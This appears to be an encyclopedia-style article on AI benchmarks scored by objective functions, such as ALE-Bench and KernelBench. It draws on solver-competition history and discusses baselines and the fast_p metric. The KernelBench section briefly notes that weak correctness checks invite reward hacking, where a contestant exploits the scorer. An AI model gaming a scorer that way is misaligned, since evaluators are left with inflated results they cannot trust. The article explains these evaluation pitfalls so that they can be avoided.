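# AI evaluations scored by an objective function instead of an answer key

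## What it means to score a task without an answer key

An objective-scored evaluation tests an AI system on a task that doesn't require a solution written in advance. The system submits a program, a trained model or a mathematical object, and a scoring program measures its quality, such as the length of a delivery route, the running time of code or the error of a set of predictions. Programming contests and machine-learning competitions ranked people this way long before language models could take part, and AI researchers have adopted many of their tasks.

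One reason to use an objective function is that a system can solve every problem on a test with fixed answers. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, held a division at its 2026 finals in which answers were either right or wrong. An OpenAI system solved all five problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). After that, only speed was left to measure. When the task is to shorten a route, a better entry can still get a better score.

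### The parts of a task

An instance is one concrete input, such as one set of delivery addresses. A submission is valid if it satisfies the task's constraints, and the feasibility check tests whether it does. The objective function assigns a number to every valid submission, which the contestant tries to maximize or minimize. The scorer is the program that runs the check and computes the number. The search budget is the time, money, model calls and scorer calls the contestant may use before the final submission.

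A task is objective-scored when an objective function determines its score, so the scorer needs no reference solution. The task still qualifies if someone knows the best solution, because the scorer never uses it.

AtCoder's contest ahc006, from November 2021, has all of these parts in a simple form. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full statement. Each instance lists 1,000 food orders on a square map 800 units wide, each with a restaurant and a customer. A courier chooses exactly 50 orders, starts and finishes at the office at (400, 400), and must visit each chosen restaurant before its customer. He can carry any number of meals at once. Distance is horizontal plus vertical movement. A route of total length T earns 10⁸/(1000 + T) points, rounded, so a shorter route earns more.

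A toy version with three orders and a quota of two fits on a page:

- Order 1 goes from restaurant R1 at (500, 400) to customer C1 at (500, 600).
- Order 2 goes from R2 at (400, 600) to C2 at (500, 500).
- Order 3 goes from R3 at (100, 100) to C3 at (700, 700).

| Route from the office and back | Legs | Length T | Feasibility check | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2, C2, R1, C1 | 200 + 200 + 100 + 200 + 300 | 1,000 | passes | 50,000 |
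| R1, C1, R2, C2 | 100 + 200 + 100 + 200 + 200 | 800 | passes | 55,556 |
| R1, C2, C1, R2 | 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 200 | 600 | fails | 0 |

The route of length 600 is the shortest in the table, but it scores nothing because the courier reaches customer 2 before collecting the meal. Without the feasibility check, it would have won. The real contest is stricter, since one invalid output among the 100 test instances sets the whole submission's score to zero.

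Each contestant submits a program that finds routes, and the program is tested on instances its author has not seen. The task therefore has two time limits. AtCoder (2021) gave entrants 240 minutes to write and improve their code, and limited the code to 2 seconds of running time and 1,024 MiB of memory. Only the 240 minutes count toward the search budget. The 2-second limit is a constraint that a valid program has to meet.

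### Why nobody needs to know the optimum

The toy problem has 18 sensible routes, because there are three ways to choose two orders and six ways to arrange the four stops so that each restaurant comes before its customer. Any route that includes order 3 must pass through both (100, 100) and (700, 700), so it is at least 2,400 long. The shortest of the other six routes is 800 long, so a person can prove by hand that the optimum is 800.

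Counted the same way, a real instance of ahc006 has about 10²²⁸ routes. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives the figure as roughly 10²⁰⁰, but the difference doesn't matter here because no computer could list that many routes either. A large count does not by itself make a problem hard. A road map also has a huge number of paths between two towns, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly by using a method that skips nearly all of them.

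Nobody has found such a method for NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving all its instances would also yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the instance's size rather than exponentially. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. The delivery problem is NP-hard when the number of orders is left open, because it includes the traveling salesperson problem as a special case. If every restaurant is at the office's door and the quota equals the number of orders, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, which is the traveling salesperson problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

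NP-hardness describes how a problem's difficulty grows over all instances. Someone may still find the best route for a particular instance and even prove that it is the best.

An author can still set and score such a problem without solving it, because measuring a route takes much less computation than finding the best one. Scoring a route in ahc006 takes about a hundred additions and fifty checks that a restaurant precedes its customer. Making an instance is just as easy. AtCoder draws coordinates at random and redraws any order whose restaurant and customer are less than 100 units apart. AtCoder describes the aim of the whole contest series as making a better solution to a problem whose optimal solution is difficult to find.

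The drawback is that the scale has no maximum score, so a score of 55,556 is meaningless without a baseline, a proven bound or another entry to compare it with. Imajuku and colleagues see this as an advantage, because scores can keep rising after AI systems have passed the best human contestants. They also note that people often beat the winning score after the contest by continuing to work on their programs.

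### How the format differs from its neighbors

Most AI benchmarks use other scoring methods. AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a Stanford catalog of detailed results from 270 benchmarks, includes examples of the main ones. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key that gives one correct option for each. In SWE-bench-Live, an agent repairs a fault in a real software project, and the project's tests are used to check whether the repair works. Many different repairs can pass, so the agent has more freedom than it would with an answer key, but all passing repairs receive the same score.

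ResearchClawBench grades attempts at scientific research against a rubric that experts have weighted. A rubric can produce a finely graded number, as an objective function does. Somebody, or some model, still has to judge whether the work meets each criterion, and two judges may disagree. In Live-Agent Risk, where models play the board game against each other, the outcome is a win or a loss and depends on who else sat at the table. The 800-unit route is 800 units long whoever measures it and whoever else has entered. (Contest organizers often turn lengths into ranks afterwards, and then rivals matter again.)

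A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to its format. The same catalog lists SVRPBench, a vehicle-routing benchmark, with the cost of every route preserved. It also lists FrontierOR, which takes its problems from operations research (the applied mathematics of planning and logistics) and evaluates whether a model's programs produce feasible solutions.

### Four families of benchmark

Heuristic programming contests are the clearest examples. ALE-Bench, which Sakana AI built with AtCoder, lets AI systems enter 40 past AtCoder contests under nearly the original conditions. The problems include routing, planning, puzzles and controlling several agents at once. Some contests lasted about four hours and others one to two weeks. In ahc039, the program has to draw a single polygon with sides parallel to the axes. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes the final score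 as the sum of the results on 150 private instances. Sakana AI also reports that its agent won a live contest against 804 people.

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* consists of 250 workloads written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The AI system being tested must write faster code to replace the library's operations. *KernelBench* sorts the tasks into levels, the first of which has 100 single operations. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the reference program.

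In machine-learning competitions, entrants build a model that must predict well on data it has not seen. MLE-bench, from OpenAI, draws its tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions for people. This family of tasks is the closest to having an answer key, because every row of the held-back data has a recorded outcome. But nobody has written down a rule that produces those outcomes from the inputs, and noise in the data usually makes a perfect score impossible without cheating. Results are often reported as medals. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives medal rates averaged over three runs on a smaller version of the benchmark, and distinguishes valid submissions from competitive ones.

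A computer can directly verify the quality of a mathematical construction. In 2025, Google DeepMind ran its coding agent AlphaEvolve on a collection of construction problems. One was the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A submission is a list of sphere centers, the feasibility check confirms that no two spheres overlap, and the objective is the length of the list.

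### Three kinds of measurement

These families differ in how reliable a single score is. For a fixed object, such as a list of sphere centers or a finished delivery route, the score is computed exactly, so anyone who repeats the computation gets the same value.

Running time varies from run to run with the temperature of the chip, other work on the machine and the time it takes to start the program. This variation matters most when a kernel runs very briefly. One of KernelBench's original tasks, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds, so an error of 0.005 milliseconds would change the result by 38 percent. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lengthened the task to 6.97 milliseconds, which reduces the effect of the same error to less than 0.1 percent.

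Prediction error on held-back data is a statistical estimate, because the organizers want to know how the model would do on all future cases but can test it only on a sample. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of 1,000 held-back rows, the standard error of that figure is a little under one percentage point (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000). A rival at 90.5 percent may or may not be better, although comparing the two row by row can sometimes settle it. Repeating the test helps less than it does with timing, because running the same model over the same rows again returns the same 90 percent. Only more data narrows the uncertainty.

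A single task can involve all three. The length of a route in ahc006 is exact, but which route the program finds depends on how much it can search in 2 seconds on a given processor, and the 100 instances are a random sample. Imajuku and colleagues prescribe one type of rented server, which resembles AtCoder's machines, to keep the processor consistent. The system in *KAPSO* (2026) runs each accepted program several times on the public instances and averages the scores, because many contest programs make random choices as they search.

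### Two hard cases

A KernelBench task is objective-scored even though it supplies a solution, the PyTorch program that the contestant has to replace. The scorer runs that program and the new kernel on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match, allowing for small rounding differences. The program therefore serves as an answer key for the output, but only in this feasibility check. There is no key for speed, because nobody has written down the fastest possible kernel. The feasibility check is only as reliable as the inputs it uses, and a weak check invites reward hacking, in which a contestant raises the score by exploiting the scorer.

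The other case is a benchmark that clearly fits the definition but whose results someone has simplified. AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* covers the 40 contest problems, 102 models and five budgets for self-refinement, and reduces every outcome to accepted or not accepted. "Accepted", one of the verdicts in ALE-Bench's scorer, means that the program ran within its limits and produced a correctly formatted answer for which the scorer could compute a score, regardless of how high that score was.

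In the toy problem, the routes of length 1,000 and 800 would both become a 1. In the real ahc006, a program could take the first 50 orders on the list and deliver them one at a time. Its routes would be roughly 54,000 units long and earn about 1,800 points per instance. That program would also get a 1, as would the contest's winner.

As a result, two models in the ranking score exactly 1 and many others score just below. The older and smaller o4-mini-high has 0.98 and gpt-5.5-xhigh has 0.975. If each figure averages 40 problems over five budgets, which the steps of 0.005 suggest, a single verdict out of 200 separates them. The way programs were selected probably raises the scores further. For the smallest budget, according to the March 2026 version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard*, the company took 15 samples from the model and kept the one with the median score on 50 local instances.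 This tends to discard broken programs as long as most of the samples work.

Scores based on the objective can show improvements that an accepted-or-not score would mostly miss. Imajuku and colleagues (2025) used AtCoder performance, a number from roughly 0 to 3500 that depends on where an entry would have ranked in the original contest. The model o4-mini-high averaged 841 when it answered with little or no revision and 1,520 after four hours of refinement. It scored at least 400 on 92.5 percent of the problems in the quick setting and on all of them in the long one. An invalid program could hardly score that high, so the share of accepted programs probably rose by at most 7.5 percentage points.

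Reducing scores to ones and zeros still shows how reliably a model writes programs that run, and it makes the results easy to combine with those from other benchmarks. AIMS Lab's *KernelBench* likewise records whether each kernel is correct but not how fast it is. Binary results don't have to discard this much information, however. AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which covers machine-learning research tasks, also has binary results, yet Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.97 and Grok 4 scores 0.44, presumably because success there requires a certain quality as well as validity.

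Fuller results for ALE-Bench are still available from Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks and shows both average performance and contest rank, using figures from the public leaderboard. The 0.98 score means that models have nearly reached the maximum on the benchmark's feasibility check, but a reader who sees only that number could easily conclude that they have nearly exhausted the whole benchmark.

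## What operations research and solver competitions had already worked out

Operations researchers compared optimization programs for decades before language models could write one. In 1953 Hoffman and colleagues compared three algorithms for linear optimization. They found that many opinions about which was best "could only be verified by actual trial", as Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues recount in *MIPLIB 2017* (2019).

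However, a trial can mislead. Researchers may test programs on different problems or computers, tune their own program more than a rival's, or time a program that gives wrong answers. Most of the field's rules address one of these faults.

### Shared problems

In 1978 Crowder and colleagues were already asking authors to document their test problems, but passing the data from one laboratory to another was slow and expensive. Public libraries of test problems solved this. Gerhard Reinelt published TSPLIB, a collection of traveling salesperson and related routing problems, in 1991. Its largest traveling salesperson problem has 85,900 locations. TSPLIB also specifies how to compute and round each distance, so two laboratories that measure the same tour get the same length. In its most common format, for example, a diagonal step of 1.41 counts as 1.

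DIMACS, a research center at Rutgers University, has run "implementation challenges" since 1990. The organizers pick a family of problems, distribute instances in a common file format, and invite researchers to test their programs and compare results at a workshop. For the second challenge, they also handed out a small program that participants timed on their own computers, so that running times from fast and slow machines could be roughly compared.

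COCO is a platform for comparing optimizers of continuous functions. It covers black-box problems, in which a program can only submit a point and receive its value. COCO counts these scorer calls instead of seconds, so the computer's speed doesn't affect the comparison. Its standard suite has 24 functions, which it shifts and often rotates to make new instances, so a program gains nothing by always guessing the center. The designers built the functions, so they know each optimum and can set target values and count how many calls a program needs to reach each one.

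### How MIPLIB 2017 chose its benchmark set

A shared library can still favor one program if it holds too many problems of one kind. MIPLIB, which Bixby, Boyd and Indovina started in 1992, is a library of mixed-integer programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a company can't open half a warehouse. A solver is a program that accepts any such problem, looks for the best solution and tries to prove that no better one exists. The usual score is the time it takes to finish the proof.

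For the 2017 edition, a committee of 21 people, including developers from nine solver teams, reduced 5,721 candidate instances to 240.

| Step | Instances left |
|---|---|
| New submissions and those from the 2010 edition | 5,721 |
| Drop instances that simple preprocessing solves or strips of whole-number variables | 5,666 |
| Keep at most ten varied instances from each group built on the same model | 2,182 |
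| Select a balanced collection | 1,065 |
| Drop instances unsuitable for timing | 499 |
| Select a balanced benchmark set | 240 |

One group contained 360 versions of a factory-scheduling problem. Without the limit on each group, a solver good at that problem could have raised its average considerably.

To decide which instances were suitable for timing, Gleixner and colleagues ran eight solvers on every submission for up to four hours each, which took almost 40 years of processor time. An instance qualified only if at least one solver finished it within the four hours and the median solver took more than 10 seconds. The committee also excluded instances on which solvers gave inconsistent answers, unless one solver clearly had a bug.

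On the instance bc1, seven solvers reported an optimum of 3.338, and the eighth reported 3.418, which is worse because the goal is to minimize. The eighth solver had discarded the better solution during its search. MIPLIB's checking program could not have caught the mistake alone, because it tests only whether a solution obeys the constraints, and the 3.418 solution may well have obeyed them.

The committee then treated the final choice as an optimization problem. It grouped instances by structure and by how long each solver took, and required the selection to draw on the groups in balanced proportions. It wanted each solver's speed on the benchmark set, both absolute and relative to other solvers, to be similar to its speed on the larger collection.

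The rule that an existing solver must finish each instance keeps the benchmark usable, but it also excludes problems that only a future method could solve. The benchmark therefore can't measure such a method's main advantage.

### Wrong answers and new instances in the SAT Competition

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every one of a set of logical formulas true. A program that answers "satisfiable" can supply the choice, which anyone can check quickly, but it has no equally simple way to support an answer of "unsatisfiable". If a contest scored only speed, a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would finish first on every unsatisfiable instance.

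The SAT Competition, which has run in most years since 2002, requires solvers in its main track to write out a proof whenever they claim that no solution exists. A separate program checks the proof, and the claim earns nothing if the check fails. Organizers disqualify a solver that gives a wrong answer, such as "unsatisfiable" for an instance on which another entrant found a solution. Running out of time, which in recent editions means exceeding 5,000 seconds on an instance, is treated much less harshly and only adds a fixed penalty to the solver's average running time.

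Entrants would eventually tune their solvers to a fixed set of instances, so the competition also needs new ones. Since 2017 it has asked each team to submit about 20. Each instance must take an old reference solver more than a minute, and the team's own solver should be able to finish it within an hour. A team could still submit instances that suit its own solver, but every other team can do the same, and the organizers limit how many they take from one source.

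### Hooker's argument against races

J. N. Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University thought that better rules for racing algorithms against each other would not be enough. In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), he compares the usual study to a track meet, in which an investigator runs a new algorithm against known ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins.

He first argues that it is hard to compare algorithms fairly. Differences between computers are the easiest to correct for, but differences in coding skill and tuning are much harder. Most algorithms have settings that an author can adjust to suit the test problems, and nobody can say how much tuning a rival's program should get in return. A new method may also have to compete with commercial code that engineers have refined for decades.

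Later evidence supports him on tuning. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) reports that CPLEX, a commercial solver, solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB instances with automatically chosen settings, more than any other solver in the comparison. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that a solver's ranking can depend heavily on who chose the settings.

Hooker next argues that random test problems rarely resemble real ones. Standard problems tend to come from papers that introduced a successful algorithm, so problems that existing algorithms handle well are more likely to become standard. A new algorithm with different strengths then looks poor on them, and its author may never publish it. Hooker accuses nobody of dishonesty, because this selection happens even if everyone reports results faithfully.

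Hooker's most important premise is that even a fair race on representative problems doesn't show which ideas made the winning program better. Each author includes every good idea available, so competing programs differ in dozens of ways. Explaining a win is even harder with commercial programs, because vendors keep some of their methods secret.

He adds that racing wastes effort. Researchers spend months polishing code for publication, but they learn the most from trials early in the design, when they keep few careful records.

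Hooker proposes controlled experiments instead, and he illustrates them with SAT. Many SAT solvers pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, and repeat. A branching rule decides which variable comes next. To find out whether the rule matters, a researcher should compare programs that differ only in the rule. Hooker and Vinay also tested two explanations of why some rules work better. The first was that good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, and the second was that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They built mathematical models of both and derived predictions. Experiments refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second.

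The study's best running times were slower than some already published, so judged on speed alone it contributed nothing. It used plain code because the speedups in an optimized solver would have hidden the effect of the rule.

Hooker would also count search steps instead of seconds when the theory makes predictions about steps. Because a rule may save steps by doing more work at each one, he would model that work too and measure it separately.

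I find no flaw in the premise about explanation, but Hooker's claim that fairness becomes "a nonproblem" is true only because he changed the question.

A company choosing a solver wants to know which one will solve its own problems fastest, and experiments on artificial problems may not show that.

### What races are good for

Hooker considered benchmarks suitable for developing finished products but not for research, and he called the DIMACS challenges "highly beneficial". A race between solvers tests the whole program, including how its parts interact, and gives users figures they can act on.

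Solvers also became much faster while their developers were competing. Koch et al., in the paper on MIPLIB 2010, put the speedup from better algorithms alone at a factor of 55,000 over about 20 years. Public competition doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the measurements for CPLEX came from an internal set of 1,852 instances, on which its developers were trying to beat their own earlier versions.

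David Johnson, who co-edited the proceedings of the second DIMACS challenge, tried to make experiments useful to both sides. *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* says that Knuth and others favored mathematical analysis in the 1960s because early experiments weren't rigorous enough. Johnson asks authors to choose instances that can support a general conclusion, write reasonably efficient code, and make their results reproducible and comparable with earlier ones. He also asks them to report anomalous results and look for explanations.

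He also objects to reporting only the best of several runs. The best run is hard to reproduce, and its running time leaves out the time spent on the others. A time limit also makes results hard to reproduce, because a faster computer searches further before the limit and may return a different answer.

### The dispute over Mittelmann's benchmarks

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published comparisons of solvers since the late 1990s. He runs the programs himself and posts the log files. Vendors used his results in advertising, and some asked him to leave their solvers out. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) says that Dash, then the owner of the Xpress solver, made this request after he published a comparison with CPLEX in 2007. FICO later bought Xpress and asked for it to be included again in 2010.

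The main dispute began in November 2018 at the annual meeting of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Gurobi, which sells a solver of the same name, claimed to be 2.69 times faster than IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than FICO's Xpress. It based these figures on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB instances in Mittelmann's log files. In Mittelmann's own results for the full set, dated 1 November, Gurobi's lead was much smaller. With 12 processor threads, CPLEX took 1.48 times as long as Gurobi on average, and Xpress took 2.01 times as long.

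Besides the choice of instances, the reporting of scores was also a problem. FICO's *MIP Benchmarking* objects that an unnamed "FICO competitor" presented a penalized score as a speed ratio. Such a score multiplies the time counted for some unsolved instances, so the ratio of two scores does not measure how many times faster one program runs than the other.

On 7 November Gurobi retracted the claims in full. It said it had thought its subset was fair and now realized it was not. It also apologized for giving the impression that Mittelmann had done the analysis. IBM and FICO asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all his benchmarks, and he decided to remove Gurobi's as well. FICO announced its withdrawal publicly on 27 December, saying that public benchmarks were of limited value to its customers. Mittelmann attributes both companies' requests to Gurobi's advertising.

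Using a subset can be acceptable. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) tests on 59 of the 240 instances. It draws 60 at random with a stated seed, then names the one it excludes and explains why. Readers can repeat the selection and see that nobody picked the instances for their results.

Gurobi later returned to the benchmarks and led the MIPLIB table that Mittelmann showed in 2023. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Gurobi left again in August 2024, and the vendor of MindOpt followed on 24 December. Gurobi said that many test sets were too small by current standards, and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to check solutions rigorously and detect solvers that developers had tuned too closely to the tests, particularly with machine learning.

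Mittelmann (2026) also worries about tuning, and describes two defenses in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*. He keeps 16 of the 65 instances in one benchmark hidden, and he shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB instances. Shuffling leaves the problem mathematically unchanged but can change the path a solver takes.

At a 2025 meeting, a solver called OptVerse averaged 117 seconds on the shuffled instances, against 133 for COPT. After Mittelmann changed the random seed and reran the test, OptVerse took 173 seconds and COPT 101. OptVerse seems to have been tuned to the first shuffle, although the software versions may also have changed between the two runs.

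### The virtual best solver

The average doesn't show how often the overall winner loses on individual instances. Researchers therefore compute a virtual best solver, an imaginary program that matches the fastest entrant on each instance. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) describes it as a perfect oracle that always picks the right solver. Suppose solver A needs 10 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, while solver B needs 1,000 and 10. Both average 505 seconds, but the virtual best averages 10.

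A large gap between the virtual best solver and the best real solver means that the solvers have different strengths, so a user could gain by learning to predict which one suits which problem. Gleixner and colleagues found that each of their eight solvers was the fastest on at least one instance. In their tests, 385 instances were each solved by only one solver, so removing even a mediocre solver could lose solutions that no other solver had found.

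The virtual best also measures a whole field's progress without depending on one company. On the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set, the virtual best solving time of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress fell from 36.3 seconds at the library's release to 13.5 seconds in December 2018, on the same hardware.

Some of the virtual best's advantage is luck, though. Small changes such as a new random seed can alter a solver's running time considerably, and the virtual best keeps only the lucky outcomes. In Mittelmann's 2013 results for 25 awkward problems, where lower scores are better, Gurobi scored 1.65 in a single run and 0.75 when he took the best of five seeds. A fair test of whether several solvers complement each other would therefore compare them with a single solver given the same number of attempts.

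### Which rules AI evaluations use

AI evaluations have adopted most of the rules that a scorer can apply automatically. ALE-Bench and KernelBench give every system the same tasks and check its output before scoring it. ALE-Bench also keeps some instances private and specifies a type of server. In AtCoder's ahc006, a program loses its whole score if one output is invalid, a rule that resembles the SAT Competition's treatment of wrong answers.

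New problems are less common. ALE-Bench can generate new instances, but its problems come from past contests, and a model's training data may include discussions of them or winning programs. A live contest avoids this, but a system can enter each one only once.

Controlled experiments are also rarer than rankings. If a company releases a new model with a new scaffold and a larger search budget, readers can't tell from a higher score which change helped. Imajuku and colleagues compared o4-mini-high with little revision to the same model with four hours of refinement. This is closer to what Hooker wanted because the model stays the same, but it still doesn't separate the value of feedback from that of extra attempts.

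AI reports usually give a final score but not how quickly the system reached it. Solver researchers have begun to measure this. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) tracks how far a solver's best solution is from the optimum throughout the run, and gives the largest penalty while the solver has no valid solution. The same record for an AI system would show whether the last three hours of its run had improved its solution.

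AI reports rarely include the virtual best either, even though it would show whether different models fail on the same tasks. Computing it requires every system's score on every task, and AIMS Lab's accepted-or-not verdicts for ALE-Bench are too coarse for that.

Independent testing is harder to arrange because it costs money and needs access to the models. Sakana AI helped build ALE-Bench and also reports its own agent's results on it. Publishing full logs makes such results easier to check. It did so in 2018, when Mittelmann's files were sound but Gurobi's selection from them was wrong.

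## Baselines and what an improvement is measured against

In a solver race, evaluators can compare the programs' times with each other. A system that writes a GPU kernel often has no competitor on the same task, so evaluators compare its kernel with existing software, called the baseline. They usually report the speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. If the baseline takes 6 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 3, the speedup is 2. A speedup below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

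A slow baseline raises every speedup. Suppose three kernels for one task take 2, 3 and 5 milliseconds. Against a baseline of 6 milliseconds, their speedups are 3, 2 and 1.2, so all three look like improvements. If a different setting cuts the baseline to 3 milliseconds, the speedups fall to 1.5, 1 and 0.6.

When systems share a baseline, changing it doesn't change their order. A weak baseline therefore does little harm when comparing which system writes the fastest kernel for a task, but it can make the kernels seem worth using when they aren't.

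### Four programs that can serve as the baseline

Reports of speedups often say only that a kernel is faster than "PyTorch" or "the baseline". That can mean any of four programs:

- The reference program defines the correct output. Its author may have written it for clarity and ignored speed.
- The default library is standard software with its original settings. For PyTorch this usually means eager mode, which runs each operation separately.
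- The configured library is the same software as practitioners set it up. They may allow faster but less precise arithmetic, or use torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that can combine several operations before running them.
- The fastest known implementation is the best code available for the task, often a kernel that specialists wrote for one type of chip.

The times below are invented, for a candidate kernel that takes 2 milliseconds.

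| Baseline | Baseline's time | Candidate's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 20 ms | 10 |
| Default library | 6 ms | 3 |
| Configured library | 2.5 ms | 1.25 |
| Fastest known implementation | 1.6 ms | 0.8 |

For example, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which AI agents write kernels for SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark. The kernels were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile on Amazon's own GPUs, but only 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline on the benchmark's official site.

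Qu and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed, which they say accounts for a factor of 1.19, and torch.compile took 2.11 times as long as NVIDIA's baseline. Multiplying the smaller result by both factors gives the larger one (4.47 × 1.19 × 2.11 = 11.2). However, if torch.compile ran on the same fast GPUs, the higher clock speed should have helped both programs, and the slower baseline would explain nearly all of the gap.

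A fair speedup requires timing the baseline and the new code on the same machine with the same settings, because differences in clock speed between machines affect the result. During its search, the Amazon system divided NVIDIA's published baseline times by times from its own faster GPUs, so its internal speedups were too high.

The configured library is sometimes the easier baseline. In the original KernelBench tests, torch.compile was sometimes slower than eager mode on small single operations because it added a fixed delay to each run. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that kernels from the model DeepSeek R1 were faster than eager mode on 12 percent of those tasks and torch.compile on 38 percent.

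### How KernelBench counts improvements

KernelBench has 250 problems in three main levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

Each problem includes a function that generates inputs of a fixed size. The scorer checks the new kernel's output on five random inputs, then times the kernel and the supplied PyTorch program over repeated runs. The supplied program normally runs in eager mode, so it serves as both the reference program and the default-library baseline.

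The levels give a model different opportunities to improve on PyTorch. Many Level 1 operations call kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned. At Level 2, a model can fuse several operations into one kernel, which saves time because the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to its slow main memory and read it back. At Level 3, a model can also choose which parts of the network to rewrite.

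Written as a formula, the benchmark's main measure is:

fast_p = (number of problems with a correct kernel and speedup > p) / (number of all problems)

Suppose a model writes kernels for five problems, and the baseline takes 10 milliseconds on each. The last column shows what happens if a better setting cuts the baseline to 5 milliseconds.

| Kernel | Correct? | Time | Speedup over 10 ms | Speedup over 5 ms |
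|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 ms | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B | yes | 8 ms | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| C | yes | 10 ms | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | yes | 20 ms | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | no | 1 ms | 10 | 5 |

With the slower baseline, kernels A and B have speedups above 1, so fast_1 is 2/5, or 40 percent. Only A has a speedup above 2, so fast_2 is 20 percent. Kernel C doesn't count toward fast_1 because it only matches the baseline's speed, and E never counts because its output is wrong. With the faster baseline, fast_1 falls to 20 percent and fast_2 to zero.

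One extreme speedup can't dominate fast_p, because each problem counts at most once. For the same reason, speedups of 1.01 and 100 count equally toward fast_1, so it helps to report fast_p at several values of p.

When the Scaling Intelligence Lab published the benchmark in February 2025, the best models were faster than eager mode on fewer than 20 percent of problems in a single attempt. DeepSeek R1's fast_1 was 12 percent at Level 1, 36 percent at Level 2 and 2 percent at Level 3. After ten rounds of feedback from error messages and timing profiles, its scores rose to 43, 72 and 18 percent.

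### A harder baseline and a stricter check

By 2026, kernels written by the strongest models appeared to run faster than PyTorch on average. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Stanford tested whether this was true. In May 2026, they gave seven models the standard KernelBench prompt. Each model wrote five independent kernels per problem without seeing any test results, and the team counted only the fastest correct one. All tests ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

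The original KernelBench baseline multiplies ordinary 32-bit matrices without using Tensor Cores, circuits in recent NVIDIA chips that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly. Zhang and colleagues' first change was to turn on TF32 in the baseline, which takes a single line of code. This mode uses Tensor Cores and keeps fewer digits of each input. They say it can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast, with negligible loss of accuracy for running neural networks.

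The second change was to the feasibility check, which originally used random inputs between 0 and 1. It now also tests each kernel on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel that fails on any of the four sets counts as incorrect, but the timing uses only the original inputs. The input dimensions don't change, because tuning a kernel to known dimensions is a normal way to make it faster.

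With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. No model averaged 1 or more at any level. These averages are geometric means over only the problems that each model solved correctly.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels | fast_1, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 51.4% |
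| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 40.9% |

Writing a correct kernel was much easier than writing a fast one. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99 percent of the Level 2 problems but averaged 0.65 there.

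The best kernels from GPT-5.5 were faster than PyTorch on 53 percent of all problems and on 65 percent at Level 2, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that most kernels were modestly slower doesn't hold for them. GPT-5.5's average speedup is below 1 because its slow kernels lost more than its fast ones gained. An engineer could avoid those losses by keeping PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower. *Kernel Forge* (2026) describes a tool that does this, replacing an operation only when measurements support the change.

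### Which change mattered at which level

Zhang and colleagues scored the same kernels with each change alone and with both together to separate their effects. At Level 2, turning on TF32 cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the stricter check lowered it to 0.85. At Level 1, the stricter check cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding TF32 lowered it to 0.90.

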